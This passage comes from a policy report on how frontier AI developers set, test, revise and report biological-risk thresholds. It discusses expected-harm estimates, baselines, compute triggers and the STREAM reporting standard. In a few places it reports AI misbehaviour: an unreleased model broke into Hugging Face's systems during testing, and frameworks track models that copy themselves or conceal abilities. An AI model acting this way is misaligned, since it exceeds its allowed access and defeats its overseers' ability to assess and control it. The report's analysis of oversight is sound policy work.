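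The upper tiers are harder to reconcile. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists for a team that already has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. OpenAI asks whether a model could enable an expert to create something new, or do the whole job without human help. A model that made experts more productive might meet OpenAI's condition but not Anthropic's, because it could not stand in for an expert the team lacked. Google DeepMind has no equivalent tier, and OpenAI had not published a test for its own when Anterola and colleagues made their comparison.

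Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI use two thresholds in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, first published in July 2025. A red line marks outcomes they consider intolerable, and a yellow line serves as an early warning. A model below both lines is in a green zone and can be used routinely with monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend deployment, development or both. Assessors place a model in a zone by considering where it will be deployed, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. The American companies' lower tiers work much like the yellow line, since crossing one leads to more safeguards rather than a halt.

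### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold depends only on what a model can do. A risk threshold depends on how likely harm is and how bad it would be, so whether a model crosses it can change with the model's users and safeguards. Similarly, a town can tie its flood warnings to the height of the river, which anyone can read from a gauge, or to the damage it expects, which also depends on the flood walls and how many people live behind them.

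OpenAI's High tier is a capability threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to a risk threshold because it refers to additional expected harm. Discussing the two companies' cybersecurity thresholds, Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's without reaching Google DeepMind's.

Evaluators can test a model against a capability threshold before release, but the result doesn't reflect the circumstances in which the model will be used. A model available only to forty vetted researchers gets the same label as one that anybody can download. A risk threshold accounts for this difference, but estimating risk requires many uncertain inputs, and a company eager to release a model can usually find favourable ones. Anterola and colleagues, following earlier research, combine the two approaches. Assessors estimate risk to decide where to set the capability threshold, and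 evaluators then test each model against it.

This arrangement works only if somebody first decides how much risk is tolerable. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state that limit as a probability and a severity. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this part of the review. If a company doesn't state a limit, its choice of safeguards is the only indication of how much risk it considers acceptable.

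A threshold should also lie below the intolerable level, since models can improve unexpectedly and tests can miss abilities. Suppose a developer considers a tenfold increase in the risk of misuse intolerable. It thinks the true increase could be twice what its tests show, and could double again before the next round of testing. It should then act when its tests show a 2.5-fold increase, because 2.5 × 2 × 2 = 10.

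### Attempts, success and harm

Anterola and colleagues base their risk estimates on expected harm, which is the average harm per year that a given route would cause:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The increase due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, added up over all the routes that assessors consider.

Most routes have several steps, and an attempt succeeds only if every step does. If four steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the chance of completing all four is their product, 0.001, or one in a thousand. An AI model that made the first step certain would double this to 0.002, while one that made the second step certain would raise it tenfold, to 0.01. Raising the second step from 0.1 to just 0.3 would increase the overall chance to 0.003, which is still more than perfect help with the first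 step would achieve.

Now suppose that there are two attempts a year and that each success would harm a million people. Without AI, the expected harm is 2,000 people a year. Perfect AI help with the first step would raise that by 2,000, to 4,000, while perfect help with the second would raise it by 18,000, to 20,000. AI might also persuade more people to try. Five attempts a year at the original odds would raise expected harm to 5,000, a larger increase than perfect help with the first step would cause.

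A model can therefore score very well on a test yet add little risk, if the test covers a step that was never much of an obstacle. Anterola and colleagues think something like this is true now, but expect it to change as design tools and automated laboratories lower the practical barriers.

The estimate is wrong if the steps depend on one another. In the example, the people who pass the second step might be the same skilled tenth who would pass the fourth. Everyone who passed the second would then pass the fourth, and the overall chance would be 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.01, ten times the original figure. This is plausible because successes in Active Site's laboratory trial were concentrated in a few people. Assessors can correct for it by estimating how likely each step is for a particular kind of person who has already passed the earlier ones, but they then need evidence about those people,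 who are few.

It also fails if steps are replaceable. If the second step can be completed in two independent ways, each with a probability of 0.1, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which nearly doubles the overall probability of success. If a new tool lets people skip a step, the difficulty of that step no longer lowers the overall probability.

Nobody can check the resulting number against experience. Cybersecurity assessors can compare their estimates with thousands of reported breaches, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide a comparable record of attempts, success rates or harm. The probabilities are organised expert opinion, and more careful surveys can reduce disagreement between experts without showing that the experts are right.

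### Why there is no common biological floor

Anterola and colleagues wanted to turn the companies' lower tiers into a common minimum threshold that outsiders could audit and any company could make stricter. In July 2026 they concluded that nobody could yet set one for biology. It would require an unsaturated, widely validated test that covered the whole route to harm, and no existing test met all three conditions.

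Models could still score higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, and several companies used it, but it covers only part of the route. OpenAI's long written questions about biological threats were saturated. Anthropic's trials with experts came closest to complete coverage, but no other company had run them and outsiders couldn't repeat them. No expert survey had estimated every step separately, compared the results with an explicit baseline and won acceptance across companies.

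They did describe how a floor could work once the evidence exists. Experts would estimate a range for how much AI helps with each step. A computer would then draw values from those ranges many times, calculating the overall increase in the chance of success each time. A model would cross the floor if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a limit set beforehand. If the limit were a doubling, a one-in-ten chance of more than a doubling would be enough.

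The increase would also have to come mainly from the steps that currently hold people back. This condition prevents a saturated quiz from triggering the floor, but it relies on experts knowing which steps those are. They may not, since the two analyses of the laboratory trial disagreed about what caused most of the failures on one task.

Because cybersecurity has better tests, Anterola and colleagues could propose a minimum threshold for it. A model would cross it by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network even once. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI's policy triggered extra safeguards for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no cybersecurity threshold to apply to the stronger model. In biology, the companies have similar thresholds, but outsiders have no agreed way to tell when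 a model crosses one.

### Ruling a threshold in or out

Evaluators rule a threshold in when they have good evidence that a model has crossed it, and rule it out when they have good evidence that it hasn't. For many models, they can do neither. A developer that acts only when the threshold is ruled in treats those models as safe, while one that acts unless it is ruled out treats them as dangerous.

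In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated its lower threshold as crossed and released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. People in its planning trials had done almost twice as well with the model as without it. OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-5 that summer. In November, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold. Each company used its own tests and threshold wording, so this isn't evidence that Gemini was safer.

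Suppose there is a probability p that a model has crossed the threshold. Let L be the loss from leaving a dangerous model unprotected, and C the loss from protecting a harmless one. Precaution has the lower expected loss when pL > (1 − p)C, which means when p > C/(C + L). If L is 99 times C, a developer should take precautions once p exceeds 1%.

Nobody knows these values precisely, but the formula shows that how much evidence a developer needs depends on the response. Filters that sometimes frustrate biologists can be justified even when the probability of harm is low. Withholding a model that would speed up medical research sacrifices far more benefit, so it requires stronger evidence or a larger potential loss.

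When a company treats a threshold as crossed as a precaution, it can also have less reason to find out whether the model actually crossed it. It then tends to treat later models the same way, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In its April 2026 report on Opus 4.7, almost a year after the first precautionary decision, Anthropic wrote of the lower threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes".

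Anthropic criticised its upper threshold more sharply. The text then in force applied to models that could "significantly help" capable teams produce novel weapons. Anthropic wrote that "many models already" did so if the text was taken at face value. It called this a very literal reading that didn't match the risks the policy was meant to address, and judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but if a company sets aside the literal meaning of its own threshold, outsiders can't use the text to predict or check its decisions.

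The following month Anthropic (2026) revised the upper threshold to the version described in the table above. "Functionally substitute" for a rare specialist is a higher and clearer bar than "significantly help", though evaluators still have to decide what counts as a substitute.

Current benchmarks help little with that decision. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the expert baseline. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct step up in biological ability. A score like that makes it hard to rule out that the model has crossed the lower threshold, but it is very little evidence of whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist.

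### What crossing a threshold can trigger

The mildest response is to add safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include red-teaming, rewards for people who report weaknesses, security against theft of the model's weights, and classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen requests and answers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to at least these protections at both biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry at the upper threshold, including security against well-resourced attackers, but says it cannot promise to follow them alone.

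Developers should specify whom a safeguard covers, including staff and contractors, because it reduces risk only where it is running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's biological filters did not cover the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched these exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, all but 62 of which came from its own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. The search found little sign of misuse, but the safeguards introduced with Opus 4 took eleven months to reach every user.

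A developer can also restrict access, for example by offering the riskiest abilities only to vetted users. Anterola and colleagues represent this by multiplying the harm due to AI by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's interface and lower for vetted access. It can exceed 1 for a model with downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards. If the factor for vetted access were 0.2, the increase of 18,000 in the earlier example would fall to 3,600. These factors are guesses, and the real effect would depend on how well the developer vets and monitors its users.

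Delay gives a developer time to build safeguards it lacks. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some training work in August 2026 after finding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded in September that Astra had reached the threshold and required stronger safeguards for its release. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Although the case did not concern biology, it shows that a threshold can interrupt a leading developer's work.

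Finally, a developer can decide not to release a model. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented the company's measures as voluntary steps towards the legislation he proposed. An unreleased model still carries some risk, because staff can use it and thieves might copy it, so the company has to secure it.

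Some critics think the stakes are lower for models that a company can withdraw. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happened, and that the company could then shut off access. This argument is reasonable for harms that grow gradually but weaker for pandemics, because the first serious misuse could start an outbreak that shutting off the model would not stop. It also doesn't apply to downloadable models, which nobody can recall.

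### Fixing the response beforehand

Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies set a measurable standard of safeguards for each measurable threshold of danger, and pause development or deployment if they reach the threshold and can't meet the standard. Few of the policies they reviewed had anything close to this. The policies scored between 8% and 34% overall on criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development. Some of the policies, including Anthropic's, have since changed.

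One reason to decide early is that little time remains later. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. During the evaluation, it reported that one early version rarely refused certain hazardous requests when OpenAI's outer filters were off, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version. OpenAI could do this quickly because it already had safeguards to adjust. A company that learned four days before release that it needed a system for vetting users could not have built one in time.

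Another reason to set the threshold in advance is commercial pressure. By the time a model is finished, its developer has spent a great deal of money on it, and rivals may be about to release their own. A result that would have seemed alarming a year earlier can then look tolerable. An advance commitment doesn't remove this temptation, but a company that gives in has to break or rewrite a public rule, and outsiders can see it do so.

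Anthropic argues that it can't yet specify in advance, in great detail, which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which protections will then be needed. Instead, it asks developers for a strong argument that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. There is a good case for this flexibility, since a rule written around one benchmark can become useless once models score near the top of it. But Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

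OpenAI leaves a similar gap. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The commentary on the framework approved of the kinds of safeguard OpenAI listed but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, in November 2026 the company added a requirement for safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. Safety cases make the reasoning easier to examine, but someone still has to decide how strong the argument must be.

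A developer can commit to a result without committing to a technique. For example, it could promise that if it can't rule out that the model doubles novices' success rate, only vetted users will get the model until an independent red team has spent 500 hours trying to defeat the safeguards without finding a reliable method. These numbers are invented, and a real standard would need better ones, but outsiders could check whether the developer had kept the promise. The promise would also settle before launch week that the model stays with vetted users if the tests are inconclusive or the safeguards are late.

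## How should tests and thresholds change as models improve?

A promise to restrict a model once it doubles novices' success rate can go out of date in several ways. Models may score near the top of the test meant to detect the doubling. Novices may get better tools elsewhere, so that "doubling" needs a new baseline. Automated laboratories may make a smaller increase dangerous, which would make the threshold too high. These problems need different remedies, and a developer that treats them as the same problem could loosen a threshold while appearing only to update a test.

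### Replacing a test that models have outgrown

According to the summary that Anterola and colleagues compiled, GPT-4o partly saturated OpenAI's long written questions about biological threats in August 2024, and GPT-5 fully saturated them only a year later.

Improvements are harder to detect when models already score near the top of a test. If one model gets 50% of questions right and its successor gets 75%, the odds of a correct answer have tripled, from 1:1 to 3:1. The same tripling raises a score of 90% to only about 96%. If each model answered its own set of 100 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points in the first case and 7 in the second, so the 25-point gain would be clear but the 6-point gain could be chance.

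SecureBio has written a second version of the Virology Capabilities Test that gives models fewer shortcuts to the right answer. According to SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so shortcuts probably explain little of its score on the original. Scores may differ more when other tests are replaced. If a model scored 61% on an old test and 45% on its successor, it would fall below a 50% threshold even though the model hadn't changed. Evaluators should give both tests to the same models for a while and set the new test's threshold at the equivalent score.

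They also need more than one test. GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by about three points on both virology tests but did worse on molecular biology and on highly specialised knowledge. A developer that chose its test after seeing these results could report either progress or decline.

New tests usually appear before anyone knows which scores should cause concern. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests used for the company's High and Critical thresholds from those that are only informational. Turner describes several new exploratory tests, including Bio-Probe, which measures whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, and EUREKA-Bench, which measures whether it can develop new computational methods. Another, from Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow a model can carry out alone. OpenAI also piloted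 an exercise in which outside experts tested the model's ability to produce novel ideas about threats.

OpenAI says it has no indicative threshold yet for the Sequitur test. A trial period is reasonable, because a threshold chosen before any model has taken a test would be a guess. But a developer that waits to see its own model's score can put the threshold just above it. It would be safer to use the first results to set a threshold and commit to it before the next model takes the test.

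### Comparing with 2021 or with today

OpenAI's High threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while some other developers compare theirs with what is already on the market. Anthropic's planning trials show how much the choice of baseline can matter. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as the internet-only group, and those using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic had set a mark of 2 in advance, which Opus 4.5 narrowly missed. If the two trials are comparable, Opus 4.5 was only about 8% more helpful than Opus 4 (1.97/1.82), so it would have shown little improvement over a baseline that included the older model.

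Small changes between models are also hard to measure. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, but Anterola and colleagues warn that such differences may be noise in small trials. A developer that tested each model only against the last one might never find a significant difference, even if the total increase became very large.

A moving baseline is still better for measuring what a particular release adds. Suppose novices succeed at a task 1% of the time with the tools of 2021, 10% of the time with models that anyone can already download, and 10.5% of the time with a new model. Against the fixed baseline of 2021 tools, the new model makes success 10.5 times as likely. But withholding it would lower the success rate by only half a percentage point, and would deny biologists whatever benefits it has.

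Both figures are useful, but for different decisions. A government preparing for outbreaks needs to know that the chance has risen tenfold. A company deciding whether to withhold one model also needs to know how much withholding it would change that chance.

The moving baseline is easy to abuse, though. A company might count its own earlier releases as part of the market, and so use the risks it has already created to justify adding slightly more. It might also count a rival's model that is available only behind strong filters, which a malicious novice couldn't use in the same way. The baseline should include only the help that such a novice could get.

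A fixed baseline is also hard to reproduce. Evaluators can't give volunteers the internet of 2021, because search engines now show AI-written answers and many volunteers have used chatbots for years. Statistical offices handle a similar problem in measuring prices by periodically adopting a new base year and linking the new series to the old one. Evaluators could do the same. If one study found that the tools of 2025 tripled novices' success compared with 2021, and another found that a new model doubled it compared with those tools, the total increase would be sixfold. The errors would multiply too, so each link would need a good study.

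### Correction or retreat?

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Some changes fixed problems, but several also gave the company more freedom.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tests every three months to catch improvements from further training and new tools. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. That is a good reason, but improvements could then go unnoticed for longer.

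Version 2.2 described cyberattacks as a potentially serious risk but did not define a threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026 without resolving the question. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview showed a large advance in this area. They also found that version 3.2, unlike earlier versions, did not specify which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a biological threshold, so outsiders learn what Anthropic counted as evidence only when they learn its decision.

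In May 2026 Anthropic raised its upper biological threshold, a month after it had conceded that many models already met the old wording if it was read literally. Critics of voluntary policies fear this sequence, in which a developer reaches a threshold and then raises it. An honest correction of a badly worded threshold would look the same to outsiders. A developer could make it easier to tell which has happened by assessing its current model under both wordings and publishing both results.

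OpenAI's changes are similarly mixed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the update ended dedicated tests of persuasion, where recent models had already reached "medium" risk, and stopped distinguishing low from medium risk. The update also added categories for models that might copy themselves or conceal their abilities. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible than the old one but said the document "isn't much of a commitment".

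### Computing power as a trigger

Governments can avoid some of these problems by using a trigger that doesn't depend on a test. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth of that. Both figures were provisional until the Commerce Department set its own, which it was supposed to update regularly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

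A developer can estimate the number of operations in a training run before it starts, and a model can't lower that number by underperforming on tests. The usual approximation is 6 × parameters × units of training data, where parameters are the numbers a model learns. The largest version of Evo 2, a DNA model released the month after the order was revoked, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9 trillion DNA letters. That gives 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²), or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, some twenty times the order's threshold.

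However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Evo 2 is worse at the most concerning tasks than its size would suggest because its training data lacked human viruses. A much smaller model trained on sensitive data could be more worrying and still fall below the threshold. An adapted version of a large model could too, if regulators counted only the computing power used to adapt it.

More efficient training also makes any fixed computing threshold less effective over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Nobody has shown that biological models improve at the same rate. If they did, an ability that took 10²³ operations to train in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²¹ three years later, and a model with that ability would fall below the threshold. Cheaper hardware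 would meanwhile put more models above the threshold, including many that pose little risk.

Regulators could lower the computing-power threshold every year, but it would then cover more harmless models. Computing power is therefore more useful for deciding which models to test, as the Johns Hopkins Center proposed, than for deciding which to restrict.

Anthropic's first policy tried to account for more efficient training by using "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing power. That solves part of the problem, but effective compute is an estimate that outsiders can't easily check.

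### When to look again

The simplest rule is to revise tests and thresholds on fixed dates. OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025 and announced the next rewrite in August 2026. In those sixteen months, the best published score on the harder form of the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 44% to well over 50%. An annual review would suit the wording of a threshold, but a test may need review at every major model release.

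A standard could also set an expiry rule for each test. For example, once models from two developers score above 85% on a test, nobody could cite a result on it as evidence that a new model is no more dangerous than the last. The cutoff would depend on the test. The rule would stop developers from relying on a saturated test just because its replacement wasn't ready.

Forecasts can help predict when a test will need replacing. Anterola and colleagues put GPT-4o at about 30% on the virology test in August 2024 and GPT-5.5 at about 52% in April 2026, a gain of 1.1 points a month. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives about 60%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's score of about 61%. Starting instead from o3's 44% in April 2025 gives a slower trend and a November forecast of 57%. If either trend continues, the best models will pass 70% between the summer of 2027 and early 2028.

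Forecasting what people can do with a model is much harder than forecasting its score, as specialists found with Active Site's laboratory trial. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI included forecasting and asked staff for regular reports recommending changes, so that the company could plan ahead.

A safety margin protects against improvement between reviews only if it is larger than that improvement. Anthropic's first policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold margin below the dangerous level. A model that had just passed its tests could therefore undergo a fourfold increase and remain below that level, but an eightfold increase between tests would have exceeded the margin.

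Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines also provide a margin, by giving an early warning before a model reaches a red line. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) assessed 18 models and could not rule out that most of them were already in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. A warning that may apply to most models can justify general precautions, but it no longer shows which new model deserves special attention. Evaluators would need another line between yellow and red to identify those models.

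Some changes can't wait for a scheduled review. Anterola and colleagues call the reassurance from practical barriers "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact". A new laboratory robot or design tool could suddenly weaken that reassurance without changing any language model's score. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named and measurable dangers, which is another reason to reopen the list of dangers when something unexpected appears.

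Incidents can reveal mistakes that tests missed. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then required monitoring of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for every model at least as capable as its Sol model, which adds about 20% to computing costs. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

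In this case, practice became stricter before the written rules did. Relying on the same sequence in biology would be dangerous because the first serious incident could be an outbreak. Near misses should therefore also trigger reviews, such as when an order for dangerous genetic material designed with AI is blocked.

### Agreeing on the signal beforehand

Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, proposed triggers of this kind in October 2026. In Panjabi (2026), *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, he recalls a night in 2023 after a virus had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already agreed to escalate if there was sustained spread between people. Surveillance data showed no unexpected rise in cases, so they decided not to alert the president. Having an agreed trigger protected them from overreacting as well as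 from missing a real emergency.

Panjabi thinks AI crossed an important line in 2026 but that nothing followed because nobody had decided what should. He pairs three signals with actions:

| Signal | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement | Independent evaluators red-team models before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design tools add watermarks and ways to trace outputs |
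| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Suppliers of synthetic DNA and automated laboratories expand their screening |

These signals concern what people do with AI, so they can't saturate the way a quiz does. But their wording is open to dispute. Novices with AI have already outscored experts on several computer-based biology tests, and officials could disagree about whether that satisfies the first signal. The third would be slow to confirm, since even Active Site's trial could easily have missed a doubling of novices' success.

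The first two actions also need to start before their signals appear. Independent testing is one of the main ways to discover that a model can replace expert judgement, and officials may be unable to recognise an AI-generated sequence without tracing tools. The signals would work better as reasons to strengthen these measures than to introduce them.

### Who may loosen a threshold

In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI therefore measures capability against a fixed baseline but lets its response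 depend partly on what its rivals do.

Public acknowledgement is a useful condition because outsiders can check it. OpenAI itself judges whether the other conditions are met, when a competitor's release has given it a commercial reason to loosen its rules. A rival could then cite OpenAI's change as grounds for loosening its own rules.

The case for letting developers revise their policies is still strong. Read literally, Anthropic's old upper threshold would have subjected many models to measures meant for much more dangerous ones. If nobody could have changed the rule, a drafting mistake would have forced Anthropic to apply those measures, and companies would learn to write vaguer rules. Developers also learn about new dangers before most outsiders do, so they should be able to tighten a threshold the same day.

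Loosening a threshold can usually wait. A developer could be allowed to tighten its rules at any time but required to get an independent reviewer's approval before relaxing them. The reasons would be published, and the old rule would stay in force until the reviewer decided. The relaxed rule would apply only to models that had not yet been tested, so that a developer couldn't rewrite a threshold to clear a model that had just crossed it. If the reviewer took two months to correct an obvious drafting error, the developer would lose two months of sales and biologists would wait longer for the model. The developer could reduce these losses by asking for the correction before it finished the model.

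## How should results be reported and checked?

Outsiders who want to know whether a company's new model is dangerous start with the model report, as would a reviewer who has to approve a looser threshold. Suppose a company reports that its model scored 55% on a private biology test and is therefore below the company's threshold. If the report doesn't describe the questions, the model version or the comparison group, readers can only take the conclusion on trust.

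STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, sets out what a model report should contain. McCaslin and colleagues wrote its 28 criteria with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for a more complete account. The information has to be in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for expert scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the test.

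### STREAM's six categories

To show that a test is relevant to a threat, a developer has to describe the threat model, state which scores would be strong evidence for or against the capability, and give an example question with an answer. It can black out sensitive details, but it should say whether the example is typical.

Nine of the 28 criteria cover test construction. The developer should report how many questions the model answered, how they were chosen if some were left out, who wrote the answer key and how the answers were marked. If an AI model did the marking, the developer should also name that model, give an example of its instructions and say whether anyone checked its marks. In a sample passage McCaslin and colleagues wrote to guide developers, three biologists re-mark a random tenth of the answers, and the developer publishes how closely they agreed with the AI grader.

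For elicitation, the developer reports the version it tested, the safeguards that were on, any attempts to bypass them, and the prompts, tools and computing limits. If it tested only an early version, it should estimate how that version's abilities differ from the released version's. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the 55% came from an unfinished model that refused a third of the questions.

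The performance category covers the model's average score and often its best one, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions, such as with extra tools. The best score matters because a single dangerous answer can do harm even if the average answer is useless.

The developer describes who took the test for the human baseline, how it recruited them, how long they had and what motivated them. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison. It may use other AI models, but that baseline changes as the models change.

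The last category is interpretation. The developer states its conclusion, how much each test contributed, and which results would have led to a different conclusion. It also says whether it recorded those results beforehand as conditions for changing its conclusion, publicly or with a credible outsider. It predicts how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people find new ways to use it, or within 12 to 24 months if anyone can download the weights. It also reports how long its staff had to consider the results before release and whether they disagreed.

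STREAM assesses only how well results are reported, so a company could earn full marks for a candid account of a badly designed test or a dangerous model. The standard also doesn't fully cover red-team exercises or uplift studies, for which McCaslin and colleagues give only preliminary advice.

### What three companies left out

Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, used it to score the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Their safety teams could object to the scores before Reed and colleagues finalized them.

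For 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report met the minimum on at least one test. For eight of those 16, at least one report gave the full account. No report met any of the remaining seven of the 23 criteria.

These totals combine the best parts of all three reports, so they make each one look better than it is. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of the 22 that applied to another. The best result for any single test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google's. The number of applicable criteria varies by test. For example, criteria about graders don't apply to a multiple-choice test.

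Companies could easily have supplied some of the missing information, such as the number of questions or the experts' average, by copying it from the original paper. The seven criteria that no report met were mostly harder to meet. They included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, published a threshold for each test but did not explain how the results would combine into an overall judgement. Such gaps matter most when a company concludes that its model is safe, because readers can't tell whether any plausible result would have changed that conclusion.

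Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so typical reporting was probably worse. They have the impression that reports have become more detailed since, but nobody appears to have scored newer ones against STREAM. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, includes several items on the list: the number of runs, the length limit for each answer and the names of the AI graders. However, one report is weak evidence about the industry.

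STREAM also applies only to the tests that a company chooses to report. Suppose a model has a capability of concern, and each of five tests has a 20% chance of missing it. If the errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one test will miss the capability (1 − 0.8⁵). A company that published only that test would mislead readers without writing anything false. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, therefore includes questions about unreported tests of earlier versions. It also calls for a timeline of when evaluators ran the tests and who saw the results.

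### Openness and its hazards

Some omissions are deliberate. A full account of a test could reveal dangerous biology, or it could draw malicious people's attention to a possibility they hadn't considered, which specialists call an attention hazard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information into three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees it | What it includes |
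|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, type of participants, models tested, sample tasks, main results and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and techniques for improving a model's performance |
| 3 | Those who need it to guard against the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets |

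The Forum recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so won't create a hazard. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and selectively withhold hazardous details. When nobody knows whether a detail is dangerous, the Forum's rule keeps it within the trusted network, while under ISED's rule somebody has to justify withholding it. The Forum's members are AI companies, which also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and readers usually can't tell whether a detail was omitted for safety or commercial reasons.

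The Forum's tiers conflict with STREAM most clearly over elicitation. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation techniques, but there was no consensus, so the Forum put the details in its second tier. It suggests that evaluators could still publish general principles or the number of hours they spent. The number of hours is weak evidence of good elicitation, though, because a team can spend 200 hours on a poor approach.

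The appropriate tier can also depend on the result. If a test reveals an exploitable weakness in a model, the Forum advises against publishing the finding until the developer has fixed the problem or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed. This is sensible, but the public may then learn less about the models that cause more concern. Readers could also take an unusually sparse report as a sign that testing had found a problem, and a company could avoid this only by publishing equally little about every model.

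Some experts want companies to be more open about their tests when they claim that a model lacks a capability. Publishing the details is then less likely to help anyone misuse the model, and it lets outsiders look for mistakes in the test.

Governments have not settled how results should be reported and checked. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance to outside evaluators on behalf of ten members, including the European Union, the UK and the US. It covers automated tests but not safeguard testing or how to interpret results. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that participants at a meeting of the network considered it an open question what to share.

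### What an attestation can prove

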